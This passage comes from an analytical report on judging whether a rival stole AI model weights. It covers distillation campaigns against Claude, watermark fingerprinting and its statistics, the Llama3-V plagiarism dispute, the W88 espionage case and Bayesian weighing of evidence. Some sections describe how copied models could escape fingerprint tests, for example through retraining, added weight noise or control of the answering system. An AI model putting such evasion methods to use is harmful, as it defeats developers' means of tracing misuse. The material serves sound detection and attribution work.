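What the student learns also depends on what its makers asked the teacher to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. A model trained on the results would probably reason somewhat like Claude. Other prompts had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. A student trained that way could pick up Claude's standards for a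 good answer without training on any sentences Claude wrote.

### The scale of distillation

Of the more than 16 million exchanges that Toner mentioned to the Senate, Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Even the smallest of these campaigns is large compared with published experiments. Sun and colleagues needed only 1,000 answers to pass their planted mark to a new model, and DeepSeek allegedly collected 150,000. But a commercial model also trains on trillions of other tokens, which should dilute what it learns from Claude.

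The campaigns concentrated on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. If a rival's model resembles Claude mainly in those areas, distillation is a good explanation. It would explain shared mistakes about a subject like medieval history less well if the developer's logs show that nobody at the rival asked about it. Comparing the logs with the areas where the two models agree probably takes little work, but the logs may be incomplete. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests.

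Anthropic identified the three companies through IP addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure, not by comparing their models' answers with Claude's. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors. Anthropic traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched Moonshot's traffic to the public profiles of senior staff. It also watched MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. None of the three companies had publicly responded by the time of publication, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

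Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, because the records belong to Anthropic. But it is better evidence of distillation than similar answers would be, because it concerns the queries themselves.

### A mark in the answers

A developer can also mark its answers so that any model trained on them carries a trace. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) improves on an older method, in which the developer's software divides the vocabulary into a green half and a red half before the model picks each token. The division depends on a secret key and the previous two tokens, so it looks random to anyone without the key. The software then makes every green token somewhat more likely, and a student model trained on the answers learns a faint preference for green tokens.

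The older method also promotes green tokens that make little sense in context, which damages the answers. Xu and colleagues concentrate the boost on tokens that the student is likely to learn from. They can't see the rival's model, so they use a small model of their own, called a proxy, to estimate which tokens those are. The adjustment to each token's score is proportional to:

q × (g − L)

Here q is the probability that the proxy gives the token, g is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. Suppose there are four possible next tokens. Two are red, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and two are green, with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.2, so L is 0.6. The green tokens get adjustments of +0.16 and +0.08, and the red ones get −0.18 and −0.06. A green token with a probability near zero under the proxy gets almost no boost.

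To test a suspect model, the developer gives it many fragments of text and counts how often the next token is green. A model with no connection to the key should choose green about half the time. If f is the share of green tokens among n fragments, and f is above one half, this formula gives a cautious p-value:

p = exp(−2n(f − 0.5)²)

If 51.5% of 10,000 tokens are green, p is about 0.01. With 50,000 tokens, the same share gives a p of about 2 in 10 billion.

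In the main experiment, Xu and colleagues trained student models with 3 billion weights on about 7,500 answers to school math problems. When they set both methods so that the teacher solved the same number of problems, the new method gave a p-value of 0.01 and the older one gave 0.09.

They then tested 100 students trained on marked answers and 100 trained on unmarked ones. In the most realistic version, the tester saw only the student's text, didn't have the student's training data, and used a proxy from a different model family. With the threshold set so that none of the unmarked students matched, the new method detected 55% of the marked ones and the older method 24%. (Zero false matches in 100 trials is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.)

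The mark can seriously reduce the teacher's accuracy. At the strength used in that comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the problems, compared with about 80% with a weaker mark. Few developers would accept such a loss for ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues expect a developer to mark only the answers to suspicious requests, so the student may train on a mixture of marked and unmarked answers. In their tests, the mark faded as the marked share of the training data fell.

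The software adds this mark while the model is answering, not to the weights themselves, so a thief who copies the weights file gets an unmarked model. If a rival model's answers carry the mark, somebody probably trained it on the developer's answers, or the rival's product is passing questions to the developer's own model. If the rival's model resembles the developer's in other ways but lacks the mark, stolen weights become somewhat more likely.

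In the earlier hypothetical example, 36 of the 100 suspicious models matched the developer's: 9 derived from stolen weights, 24 distilled and 3 unrelated. Suppose the developer had marked all its answers from the start, the test for the mark catches 55% of the distilled models, and none of the other models carries the mark. Excluding the models caught by the test removes about 13 distilled models and leaves about 23 matches. The share derived from stolen weights rises from 25% to 39%.

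That is a modest gain, and some cases would confuse the test. A rival could train a stolen copy on marked answers, and the model would then carry the mark even though it was stolen. A rival could also distill a stolen copy on its own machines, producing a student with neither the mark nor the stolen weights.

### What a match is worth if the rival distilled

Stemma's likelihood ratio of about 88 compares related models with unrelated ones. If the developer already knows that the rival distilled its model, the relevant ratio is instead the share of derived models that match (87.8%) divided by the share of distilled models that match. The table shows how much the second share affects the probability of derivation after a match, assuming a prior probability of 10%.

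| Share of distilled models that match | Likelihood ratio | Probability of derivation after a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88 | 91% |
| 10% | 8.8 | 49% |
| 40% | 2.2 | 20% |
| 80% | 1.1 | 11% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The models labelled as distilled in Stemma's benchmark don't help, because they also share weights with their group. For example, Zhang and colleagues list a Mistral model that, going by its name, was trained on a DeepSeek model's answers. The benchmark counts it as related to Mistral, the source of its weights. The DeepSeek teacher isn't included, so we can't use the benchmark to check whether the student would match it.

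No one has yet measured how often Stemma reports a match between a teacher and unrelated models trained on its answers. A laboratory could do this fairly simply by training several such models on one teacher's answers, varying the number and subject of the answers, and counting the matches. Until someone does, a developer that has seen large-scale distillation by a rival shouldn't treat a Stemma match as strong evidence of stolen weights.

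### Resemblance without copying

Two models can also match when neither learned from the other. The two separately trained Pythia models agreed on 80% of prompts, and the method wrongly identified them as copies because it compared them only with ten models from other families. Those ten agreed with one of the Pythia models on just 49% to 65% of prompts, as Kuditipudi and colleagues show in their appendix. The method also needed a comparison with models trained on similar data.

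They point to the same problem in another early method. Two Mistral models they describe as independent scored 0.70 for similarity on that method's special prompts, higher than the first model scored with any of its own derivatives.

In both cases the two models came from the same developer. A foreign rival is unlikely to have training data this similar unless it stole the data, so accidental matches of this strength should be rare. But a rival that stole the data might look as if it had stolen the weights.

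Two models' fingerprints can also match because the models share an ancestor. Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, was derived from Llama 2, which thousands of people had downloaded. It might well match another Llama 2 derivative even though neither was copied from the other. Before accusing anyone, a developer should therefore test the rival's model against the public models it could have started from, including any the developer released.

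The accuser may also be dishonest. *iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) warns that if a fingerprint wasn't planted in advance, anyone who can query a model may extract one and falsely claim to own the model. An accuser could also query both models first and report only the questions on which they agree. Even two models that answered at random would agree on about 750 of 3,000 four-option questions, so the accuser could easily list 40 matches.

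The remedy is to commit to the questions before anyone queries the suspect model. Xiong and colleagues propose that a registration authority choose the secret test material and that a judge do the querying. A developer could get part of the benefit by depositing a dated, sealed list of questions with a third party.

### Llama3-V and the bamboo slips

A 2024 dispute shows what convincing evidence of copying can look like. On 29 May 2024, two Stanford undergraduates and a third researcher released Llama3-V, a model that can interpret images. Chinese internet users soon noticed that it resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model from Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. Because MiniCPM was open-source, the dispute was about whether the Llama3-V team had copied it and presented it as their own, not whether they had stolen a secret file.

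ModelBest confirmed that Llama3-V could recognize the Tsinghua Bamboo Slips, which China Daily describes as Chinese texts from the Warring States Period (475–221 BC). Liu Zhiyuan, a member of the Tsinghua team, said the team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never released the data. Liu also said that even the examples of errors were the same in both models, according to SHINE's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. The models also had the same structure and configuration file, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*.

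*Did Stanford's Llama3‑V Steal MiniCPM‑Llama3‑V 2.5?*, by the blogger Java Tech Enthusiast, gives more detailed figures, but it is a condensed repost, so they deserve some caution. On 1,000 images of bamboo slips, the two models gave identical answers for 87%. Llama3-V got 236 wrong and MiniCPM got 194 wrong, including 182 images that both got wrong. If the errors had been unrelated, only about 46 would have overlapped.

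Some overlap in errors would be natural, because a badly worn slip is hard for any model to read. The specific wrong answers are better evidence than which images the models got wrong. The figures imply that both models were right on 752 images. If each image has one correct reading, the models made the same mistake on the other 118 images where their answers matched.

The slips were good evidence because they ruled out most other explanations. The models' names suggest that both were built on Llama 3, a public model from Meta. That shared base could explain similar answers to ordinary questions, but not an ability that came from unpublished data. Distillation was possible in principle, since anyone could run MiniCPM, but the team would have had to show it pictures of ancient bamboo slips. Stolen training data could also have produced the ability, though it wouldn't explain the matching configuration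 file.

Java Tech Enthusiast also reports that MiniCPM's weights ran in Llama3-V's code after someone renamed the variables, which showed that the two models had the same design. Adding a little random noise to MiniCPM's weights produced a model that behaved almost exactly like Llama3-V, which suggested that Llama3-V's makers might have disguised a copy this way. Comparing the two sets of weights directly would have provided better evidence than either result.

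The dispute was over within a week. The team first argued that its work came before MiniCPM and that it had reused only the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens. On 3 June the two students apologized. Peng's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project* reports that they admitted their architecture was "very similar" to MiniCPM's and said they had taken the model down. Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024) adds that they admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers. Neither report describes an admission of copying the weights.

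The admission settled the matter for most people, and it came quickly because outsiders could examine both models. A company accused of stealing a closed model probably wouldn't publish its weights or apologize. The team's first defense also points to a weakness of any test based on similar answers. If two models match, either could be the copy, so the accuser also needs dated records showing which came first.

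A developer of a closed model could prepare for theft by teaching its model an obscure skill from data that it never publishes. If a rival's model later had the same skill and made the same mistakes, independent development would be a poor explanation. Distillation would also be a poor explanation, unless the developer found queries about the subject in its logs.

### Why a stolen model may not match

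The most important reason a fingerprint test may miss a theft is that investigators may have no access to the stolen model, because the rival may keep it for its own hackers. A company could also use its stolen copy to write code or produce training data while selling a model with different weights, so tests of its products would be run on the wrong model.

If the rival does sell a modified copy, further training may have weakened the fingerprint. Results from Kuditipudi and colleagues give some idea of how much, for a test that looks for traces of training order. An unmodified Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights gave a p-value of about 10<sup>-142</sup>, and four of its derivatives gave values from about 10<sup>-132</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>-27</sup>. Further training had removed much of the evidence, but more than enough remained to detect the link to the original model.

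Smaller models gave weaker evidence to begin with, so retraining could hide them more easily. An unmodified Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights had a p-value of about 10<sup>-23</sup>. Training it on a version of the same instructions that had left the larger model at 5 × 10<sup>-27</sup> raised the p-value to 0.33, which is no evidence of a match. A stolen leading model would be far larger than either, so ordinary retraining would probably not hide it from this test, but smaller models that a rival might make from it could be harder to recognize.

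The developer may also compare the rival's product with the wrong model. Thieves take whatever they can reach, which might be an unfinished snapshot or an experimental version that the developer never released. A fingerprint taken from the released model may be weaker in such a copy. Keeping old versions and their training records would let the developer compare the rival's product with those too.

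Finally, Xiong and colleagues warn that earlier fingerprint tests can fail when the thief controls the system that answers the questions.

### What the absence of a match is worth

The absence of a match can be good evidence that a particular product doesn't derive from the developer's weights. If the prior probability that it does is 10%, a failure to match on Stemma lowers the probability to about 1%.

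That calculation assumes that the published detection rate applies to the rival's model. If the true rate is 40%, the rate the best text-only method achieved on the LeaFBench benchmark, the probability falls only to about 6%. It could fall even less if the rival is trying to evade the test.

The absence of a match is much weaker evidence about possession. Suppose that half of all rivals with stolen weights would build a public product on them, and that Stemma would detect 87.8% of those products. A rival with the weights would then escape a match about 56% of the time, 50% because no public product uses them and 6% because Stemma misses the product. Finding no match would lower a 10% probability of possession to about 6%. If only one such rival in ten would build a public product, the probability would fall to just over 9%.

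Better tests would not help much, because most of the remaining probability comes from stolen copies that nobody can test. Even if half of the rivals with stolen weights used them in public products, and a perfect test caught every one of those, a rival with no match would still have about a 5% chance of holding the weights.

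## The W88 warhead case, in which weapons tests and a secret document pointed to theft

The closest documented precedent for a suspected theft of AI weights concerns a nuclear warhead. In the 1990s, American officials began to suspect that China had stolen secrets of the W88, the warhead on the U.S. Navy's Trident II missile and the most advanced in the American arsenal. Chinese weapons tests were going better than the officials had expected, and an informant who approached the CIA unprompted had given it a secret Chinese document about American warheads. The document contained real secrets, but some officials drew conclusions that neither it nor the tests could support.

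### The tests

China's warheads of the late 1970s were large, roughly comparable to American ones of the 1950s. A series of Chinese tests between 1992 and 1996 pointed to smaller, lighter warheads with more explosive power for their weight. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The China Problem* (1999) recounts that American officials suspected theft because they did not think Chinese science was advanced enough to produce such weapons alone.

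Inferring theft from China's weapons tests, like inferring it from a sudden jump in an AI model's ability, depends on how much the rival could have done without stealing. People who suspected theft pointed out that China had carried out only 45 nuclear tests by 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States. But a country that starts later already knows which kinds of weapon are possible, and it has better computers than the first country had at the same stage.

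Danny Stillman, a former Los Alamos scientist who took part in exchanges with Chinese weapons scientists, reported their account. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a report last updated in 2006, they said they had begun research on small warheads in the 1970s, but that a lack of supercomputers had held them back until a test on 25 September 1992. They had an obvious reason to deny copying, but their account is at least plausible.

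The tests were good evidence that China was developing small warheads, but they revealed little about where the designs came from, because no American could take a Chinese warhead apart and compare it with the W88.

### The document

The Energy Department oversees the laboratories that design American warheads. In April and May 1995, before the walk-in document reached the department, a few of its intelligence analysts concluded in memos that espionage had occurred. Notra Trulock, the department's intelligence director, then brought in a larger group, including scientists who had designed and tested dozens of warheads, to check that conclusion.

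The Justice Department's *The Bellows Report* (2000), a review of the case for the attorney general, gives the fullest public account of this group, despite many redactions. According to its chapter *The Predicate*, Trulock asked the experts in July 1995 whether they could rule out espionage as a probable explanation for China's progress. The walk-in document reached them during their review. It impressed one official, whose name is redacted, so much that the official proposed ending the scientists' review and going straight to a spy hunt. One participant thought the group would never have reached a consensus without the document.

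The experts finished on 8 September 1995 with nine short conclusions. According to the review team's summary of the main ones, China had obtained a limited amount of classified American warhead information, which helped by showing what was achievable and which approaches to avoid. But China might also have made the advances seen in its program on its own.

Those conclusions are compatible because they concern different questions. China had some American secrets, but the experts left open whether the warheads it tested were based on them. Similarly, whether a rival possesses stolen AI weights is a separate question from whether its own models are derived from them.

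The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) examined the document in 1999. PFIAB's *Assessments* describes it as a copy of a classified Chinese report that discusses seven American thermonuclear warheads in varying detail. Some of the information was still highly sensitive. The board did not try to settle when or why the report was written, or why it had reached the United States. Press accounts dated the report to 1988, according to the Congressional Research Service.

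### Real secrets from a planted source

The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent the walk-in. On 29 July 1996 it formally alerted the agencies that had received the document, and within two days the FBI suspended the investigation it had opened that May. On 19 August, Energy Department officials told the FBI they stood by their analysis, and the FBI resumed work. Only a few officials took part in that second look, but when the review team later interviewed the experts, none disagreed with the result.

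The experts could compare the document with the real warheads, so the walk-in's access and motives mattered much less for this part of the evidence. Someone without access to American secrets would have been very unlikely to guess such details correctly.

The CIA's conclusion that Chinese intelligence supplied the papers arguably made it more certain that China had the secrets, since China would have had whatever was in them. The Congressional Research Service mentions another theory, that a rival of China planted the papers in Taiwan. In that case, the rival might have had the secrets instead of China.

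The conclusion did cast doubt on everything that the experts couldn't check against American records, such as the document's date. It also meant that China had probably chosen what to reveal, so the document was a poor guide to what else China had. China might have left out its best material, or included everything it had to suggest it had more.

Nobody knows why China would have done this. It may have wanted to make its nuclear deterrent more credible, or to start a disruptive spy hunt. Another theory is that it wanted to make Americans suspicious of Chinese students so that the students would go home. The review team raises the possibility that China wanted to see how the United States would react, from which it could have learned whether particular details were correct. China may also have made a mistake.

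### How far the two strands were independent

The tests and the document were independent evidence in the sense that the tests would have looked the same if the document had never turned up, and the document would have contained American secrets even if China had never tested a small warhead. But they were mostly evidence for different claims, and the people interpreting them let their reading of one influence their reading of the other.

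Before they read the document, the Energy Department's analysts had already decided that espionage had occurred. *The Predicate* says that in one instance the document "acted as a mirror, reflecting what the analysts already expected to see". A House committee chaired by Representative Christopher Cox later wrote that the walk-in's information had "definitely confirmed" the suspicions raised by the tests. It confirmed that China had stolen information, but not that the new warheads depended on that information, which was why the tests had seemed suspicious.

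The tests did make the document more worrying, because a country that was developing small warheads could use details of the W88 immediately.

### The damage assessment of April 1999

The press first reported the case in January 1999, and the following month the CIA director ordered an assessment of the damage. Robert Walpole, a senior intelligence officer, led a team from the intelligence agencies, the FBI and the weapons laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), Walpole told the team to distinguish between what it knew, what it didn't know and what it couldn't know, and to separate judgments based on evidence from speculation based on experience. A panel of outside experts led by Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the assessment and agreed with it.

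The public findings keep these distinctions clear. The table follows the version in the Arms Control Association's *Key Findings of the Intelligence Community Damage Assessment*. A reentry vehicle is the part of a missile that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere.

| Finding | How the assessment put it |
|---|---|
| China obtained classified U.S. nuclear weapons information by espionage | Stated as fact |
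| China obtained at least basic design information on several modern reentry vehicles, including the Trident II (W88) | Stated as fact |
| China obtained information on various weapon design concepts and features, including those of the neutron bomb | Stated as fact |
| The information obtained by espionage accelerated China's program to develop future weapons | "Probably" |
| China used American design information to inform its own program, as opposed to replicating American designs | "More likely" |
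| The full extent of what China obtained, including whether it had blueprints or other design documents | Could not determine |
| How much of China's progress came from espionage, open sources, contact with foreign scientists or its own work | Could not determine |
| Whether China passed the classified information to other countries | Not known |

The assessment added that China's collection effort had not yet led to any new nuclear weapons deployment or any apparent modernization of its deployed forces.

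The loss of "at least basic design information" on the W88 is serious, but such information is much less than a blueprint. The assessment stated that espionage had helped China avoid unpromising designs, but did not estimate how many years this had saved. The Carnegie Endowment (1999), a think tank, complained that the findings had got lost in a "political firestorm" and pointed out that Americans might never learn how much China owed to espionage.

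### The Cox committee and its critics

The Cox committee published a much more alarming account on 25 May 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the committee reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile, and that this had given China design information "on a par with our own". The committee also believed that the thefts had helped China build and successfully test its new generation of warheads. With stolen technology, the committee said, China had leaped "in a handful of years" from 1950s designs to much more modern ones.

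The committee and the damage assessment agreed that China had stolen information about the W88. They differed mainly on how much the theft had contributed to China's new warheads. The committee thought it had contributed a lot, while the assessment said that nobody could determine how much. Even the committee expected China to use "elements" of American designs in its next weapons, which is a weaker claim than saying that China had copied the W88.

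W. K. H. Panofsky, one of four Stanford scholars who criticized the committee in December 1999, called its allegations of theft "largely unsupported". He wrote that the committee had either greatly overstated the effect of the losses or not stated it. Nicholas Rostow, a former member of the committee's staff, replied that almost all the important findings were based on classified information. That may well be true, but readers without access to that information cannot judge the findings.

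The physicist Gordon Prather also doubted the committee's findings about espionage, for a different reason. He blamed the Clinton administration for declassifying so much about nuclear weapons that China did not need to spy. The Chinese government denied stealing anything and said it had mastered miniaturization on its own.

PFIAB considered the April assessment the most accurate. It rejected the view that China had acquired very little and could do little with it, and also the view that China had nearly duplicated the W88. The board had reviewed the available intelligence and interviewed people involved in many of the studies, so its judgment is probably the best guide outsiders have.

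### From a leak to one man

Establishing that China had American secrets didn't show who had leaked them. PFIAB noted that important technical information about the W88 had been available to many government and military organizations since at least 1983, and contractors had some of it too. The document described seven warheads, and the leaks might have begun as early as 1982. But officials opened only one investigation, which covered one warhead, one group of people (bomb designers at the national laboratories) and a four-year period.

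The investigation was so narrow partly because the FBI never received the experts' nine conclusions. On 31 October 1995, Energy Department intelligence officials briefed the FBI with no weapons designer in the room. The officials made a much broader claim about what China had obtained than the experts had endorsed, and the agents left believing it was the experts' verdict. *The Predicate* says the FBI then spent years "investigating the wrong crime".

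The FBI's own files gave it reason to doubt that the design had been stolen from a single laboratory. An August 1995 cable reported that people at the CIA and the Livermore laboratory thought China could reasonably have developed its warhead without help. An October cable described this as possible but not probable, and added that the source of any leak could not be narrowed to one laboratory. Both cables relied on second-hand information, and the first contained several errors, but a few phone calls to the experts could have clarified the matter. In September 1996, agents interviewed someone who told them that the Navy and contractors had access to the plans, but they recorded this without following it up.

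Meanwhile the Energy Department had been looking for a suspect. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, another chapter of the review, concludes that the search should have been a "sieve" that produced several names but became a "funnel" that produced only two: Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, and his wife, Sylvia. Lee's name already appeared in department notes from 6 June 1995, before the experts first met and the document arrived. The final report of 28 May 1996 called him the only person the inquiry had identified with the opportunity, motivation and legitimate access. The FBI opened its full investigation two days later and largely ignored other employees named in the same report who also had access and had traveled to China.

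A made-up example shows why the narrowing was so misleading. Suppose 2,000 people had access to the leaked information, and one of them leaked it. The leaker had traveled to China and met weapons scientists there, but so had one in 50 of the others. About 41 people then fit this profile, and each has roughly a 2% chance of being the leaker. Now suppose investigators look at only 50 of the 2,000 and assume that the leaker is among them. They would expect about two people to fit, so each would seem to have a 50% chance of being guilty, even though the investigators had learned nothing new about either person.

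The mistaken claim then began to look like something several agencies had found. In September 1997, the CIA assessed China's nuclear program for the White House and attached an FBI summary that repeated what the Energy Department had told the FBI two years earlier. The CIA's paper described the walk-in document accurately and so contradicted the attachment, but the FBI officials running the case didn't notice. The review team called the attachment an "amazing example of circular reasoning".

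Whether Lee's ethnicity played a part is disputed. Robert Vrooman, a former head of counterintelligence at Los Alamos, called it "a major factor". Time reported that he had counted 13 white scientists there who had made the same visits to China and talked to the same people but had not been investigated. The review team found no evidence of racial bias. It blamed careless work and earlier suspicion of Lee, whom the FBI had first investigated in 1982. It also thought Lee deserved investigation, but not as the only suspect.

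### The prosecution

Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage. In December 1999 a grand jury indicted him on 59 felony counts of mishandling nuclear weapons information, and he spent nine months in jail without bail. On 13 September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, for copying computer files, and the judge apologized to him. The Congressional Research Service notes that the information in the charges was not classified at the time.

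The Attorney General's Review Team still took the copying very seriously. It found that Lee had downloaded some of the country's most prized nuclear weapons secrets in 1997, while he was under investigation. The FBI had wanted him to keep his access so that he wouldn't realize he was a suspect. In August 1997 its director told the Energy Department to disregard the investigation when deciding on Lee's access, but the department let him keep it for more than another year. The review team also thought the FBI could have searched his computer files at any time from 1996, but agents did so only after he signed a consent form in March 1999. Investigators thus missed a real security breach by their only serious suspect, although nobody showed that the breach had anything to do with the W88.

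The FBI widened its search in April 1999. By October 2000 the focus had reportedly moved to the Pentagon and its contractors, because intelligence agencies had concluded that Chinese spies had acquired more missile technology than nuclear secrets. Nobody has publicly identified the person who leaked the W88 information.

### Warheads and AI weights

Like the walk-in document, a genuine sample of stolen weights would prove a leak no matter who supplied it. But it wouldn't show which employee or contractor had copied the file, or whether the rival had built a product on it. The rival might also have learned a great deal by legitimate or semi-legitimate means. An AI company can study published papers and the answers of its competitors' models, much as China could draw on conferences, publications and conversations with American scientists.

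A thief with a complete weights file and enough suitable chips could be using the model within days, but someone with a warhead design still has to build the warhead. *Strategic Weapons* (Cole 1999) reported the view of Jay Davis, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, that even with blueprints of the W88, China would need years of experiments and engineering, and would have to work out how to make the parts and the tools for making them. Critics of the Clinton administration dismissed this as a whitewash. But even the Cox committee, which was alarmed by China's weapons program, expected China to begin mass-producing advanced warheads only in the following decade.

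A thief of AI weights would also learn quickly whether the file was genuine, by trying to run the model, whereas China may have needed an American reaction to learn whether its details of the W88 were right. But a small fragment of a weights file is nearly useless, while a fragment of a warhead design can be valuable by itself, since one correct measurement may save a designer months of work.

Investigators can also learn much more from a copied model than from a copied warhead if the rival sells access to the model. The Los Angeles Times' *Anemic Arsenal Clouds China’s Nuclear Threat* reported that American experts still couldn't say precisely how much China had obtained or how much it had gained. They had no way to examine the warheads. A developer with access to the rival's model can put the same questions to both models and compare the answers, though it still has to rule out distillation.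 If the rival keeps the model to itself, investigators may have even less evidence than the analysts of 1995, who could at least detect a nuclear test from the other side of the world.

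## How the kinds of evidence combine

In the W88 case, officials interpreted the weapons tests and the walk-in document in light of each other, and judged each more conclusive than it was. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with a fingerprint match and an agent's report about stolen weights. Probability theory helps mainly because using it requires the analyst to list the other explanations and state how well each one accounts for the evidence.

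### One rival and three explanations

When there are several explanations, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each one after some evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / total

H is an explanation, E is the evidence, and P(H) is the prior. P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true. The total is the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over all the explanations. Dividing each product by this total makes the resulting probabilities add up to 100%.

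Suppose a rival releases a strong model and a fingerprint test matches it to the developer's model. The rival may have derived its model from stolen weights, distilled it from the developer's model, or developed it independently. (For simplicity, independent development here includes the use of stolen methods, and the developer has already ruled out that the rival's product forwards questions to the developer's model.) An agent then reports that the product runs on stolen weights. The analyst judges this report five times as likely if it is true as under either of the other explanations.

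| Explanation | Assumed prior | Assumed chance of a match | Prior × chance | After the match | After the match and the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights in use | 2% | 88% | 0.0176 | 8.7% | 32.4% |
| Distillation | 60% | 30% | 0.1800 | 89.4% | 66.2% |
| Independent development | 38% | 1% | 0.0038 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Every input is an assumption. The 88% and 1% are the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Stemma on small open models, and they might not hold for this rival. The 30%, the priors and the strength of the report are invented. A high prior on distillation has some support, since *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) suggests that most leading models may already have been distilled from each other.

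The match makes theft more than four times as probable as before, but distillation is still about ten times as probable as theft. An analyst who forgot about distillation would use the 1% match rate for every explanation except theft and put the probability of theft at 64% instead of 9%.

The priors matter just as much. *ARCANE* (2026), a method for attributing cyberattacks, starts by giving every candidate attacker the same probability. If the analyst gave each of the three explanations a prior of one third, the match alone would raise the probability of theft to 74%. Equal priors are an assumption, in this case that theft was as likely as distillation before the analyst saw any evidence.

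### What the report and the test can rule out

To include the agent's report, the analyst multiplies the 0.0176 for theft by 5 and divides by the new total, which gives 32%. The order doesn't matter. The report alone would raise the probability of theft from 2% to 9%, and the match would then raise it to the same 32%.

A test that distilled models fail would help much more:

| Share of distilled models that match | Theft after the match | Theft after the match and the report |
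|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 32% |
| 1% | 64% | 90% |

So 64% is correct if the test almost never matches distilled models, but not if it often does. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that comparing the weights directly almost never produces such matches. That comparison, however, requires access to the rival's weights.

The agent's exact words matter for the same reason. Suppose the agent says only "we have their model", and that people at a company that distilled the model would say this as often as people at a company that stole it. The report then counts against independent development, which the match had already made very unlikely, and the probability of theft stays at 9%. The match and the report can both be quite strong evidence and still be explained by distillation.

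### Evidence that overlaps

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the pieces of evidence are independent given each explanation. In other words, if the analyst knew which explanation was true, learning one piece of evidence would not change the probability of the other. Otherwise the second probability has to take account of the first piece of evidence:

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | H and A)

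If the agent's tip prompted the developer to run the fingerprint test, the result is still valid as long as the tip didn't influence how the developer ran the test and the developer would also have reported a failure to match. However, an analyst might count the tip twice by raising the probability from 2% to 9% because of the tip, reaching 32% after the match, and then citing the tip as further confirmation. Multiplying the odds by 5 again would wrongly raise the probability to 71%.

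An analyst who treated two reports as independent would also reach 71%, but if both came from one engineer, the correct figure would still be about 32%. If the engineer suspects theft only because the two models give similar answers, the report adds almost nothing to the fingerprint test, which already found that similarity.

Analysts can overrate a source's confirmation of theft when a capability jump prompted the search for sources. Suppose that after a jump, an intelligence service asks ten sources whether the rival stole the weights. Each would say yes with a probability of 25% if it did and 5% if it didn't, independently of the others. If the service had asked only one source, a yes would multiply the odds of theft by 5. But the chance that at least one of the ten says yes is 94% if the rival stole the weights and 40% if it didn't, so learning only that "a source confirms the theft"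 multiplies the odds by about 2.4.

If the analyst learns that the other nine said no, the ten answers together are evidence against theft. The chance of exactly one yes in ten is 19% if the rival stole the weights and 32% if it didn't. The probability of theft would fall from 9% after the match to about 5%. The analyst therefore needs to know how many people the service asked.

The jump and the match can also overlap as evidence, because heavy distillation makes both more likely. Suppose half of the companies that distill do so heavily, and that 55% of their models match and 50% make a jump. With light distillation, 5% match and 10% make a jump, so the averages are 30% for both. Suppose also that 50% of models built on stolen weights make a jump, as do 10% of independent models. Multiplying the averages would put the probability of theft at 14% after a match and a jump. Treating heavy and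 light distillation as separate explanations gives 9%, so the jump barely changes the probability given by the match alone.

### Why a tiny p-value is not the probability of theft

The training-order test can give a p-value below 1 in 100 million, but this only rules out the hypothesis that the suspect model has no connection to the developer's training run. The connection need not be theft, so the p-value is not the probability that the rival is innocent. Kuditipudi and colleagues got a p-value of about 10<sup>-60</sup> for a Pythia model because a training set was mislabelled.

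Suppose the developer in the example improved the fingerprint test so that unrelated models matched only once in 100 million tests instead of once in 100. If distilled models still matched 30% of the time, the probability of theft after a match would rise only from 8.7% to 8.9%, because nearly all the false matches come from distilled models.

### The Brandon Mayfield case

In 2004 the FBI matched a fingerprint from a terrorist attack to the wrong man, and several experts confirmed the match. The fullest account of the error is *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), by the U.S. Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General.

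After the bombing of commuter trains in Madrid on 11 March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a plastic bag and sent an image of it to the FBI. Terry Green, an FBI examiner, marked seven features of the print and searched a huge database, which returned 20 candidates. The fourth was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, and Green decided that the print was his. John Massey, a retired examiner working under contract, and the head of the unit both checked the match and agreed, but they already knew what Green had concluded.

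The FBI put Mayfield under 24-hour surveillance and learned that he was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist in a child custody dispute. On 13 April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative. Two days later, without finding out why the Spanish disagreed, the FBI Laboratory said it was "absolutely confident" that the print was Mayfield's. The FBI arrested him on 6 May as a material witness, and a court-appointed expert agreed with the identification.

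On 19 May the Spanish police announced that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went free the next day. According to a later review by the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, he had spent 14 days in custody, and the FBI formally apologized.

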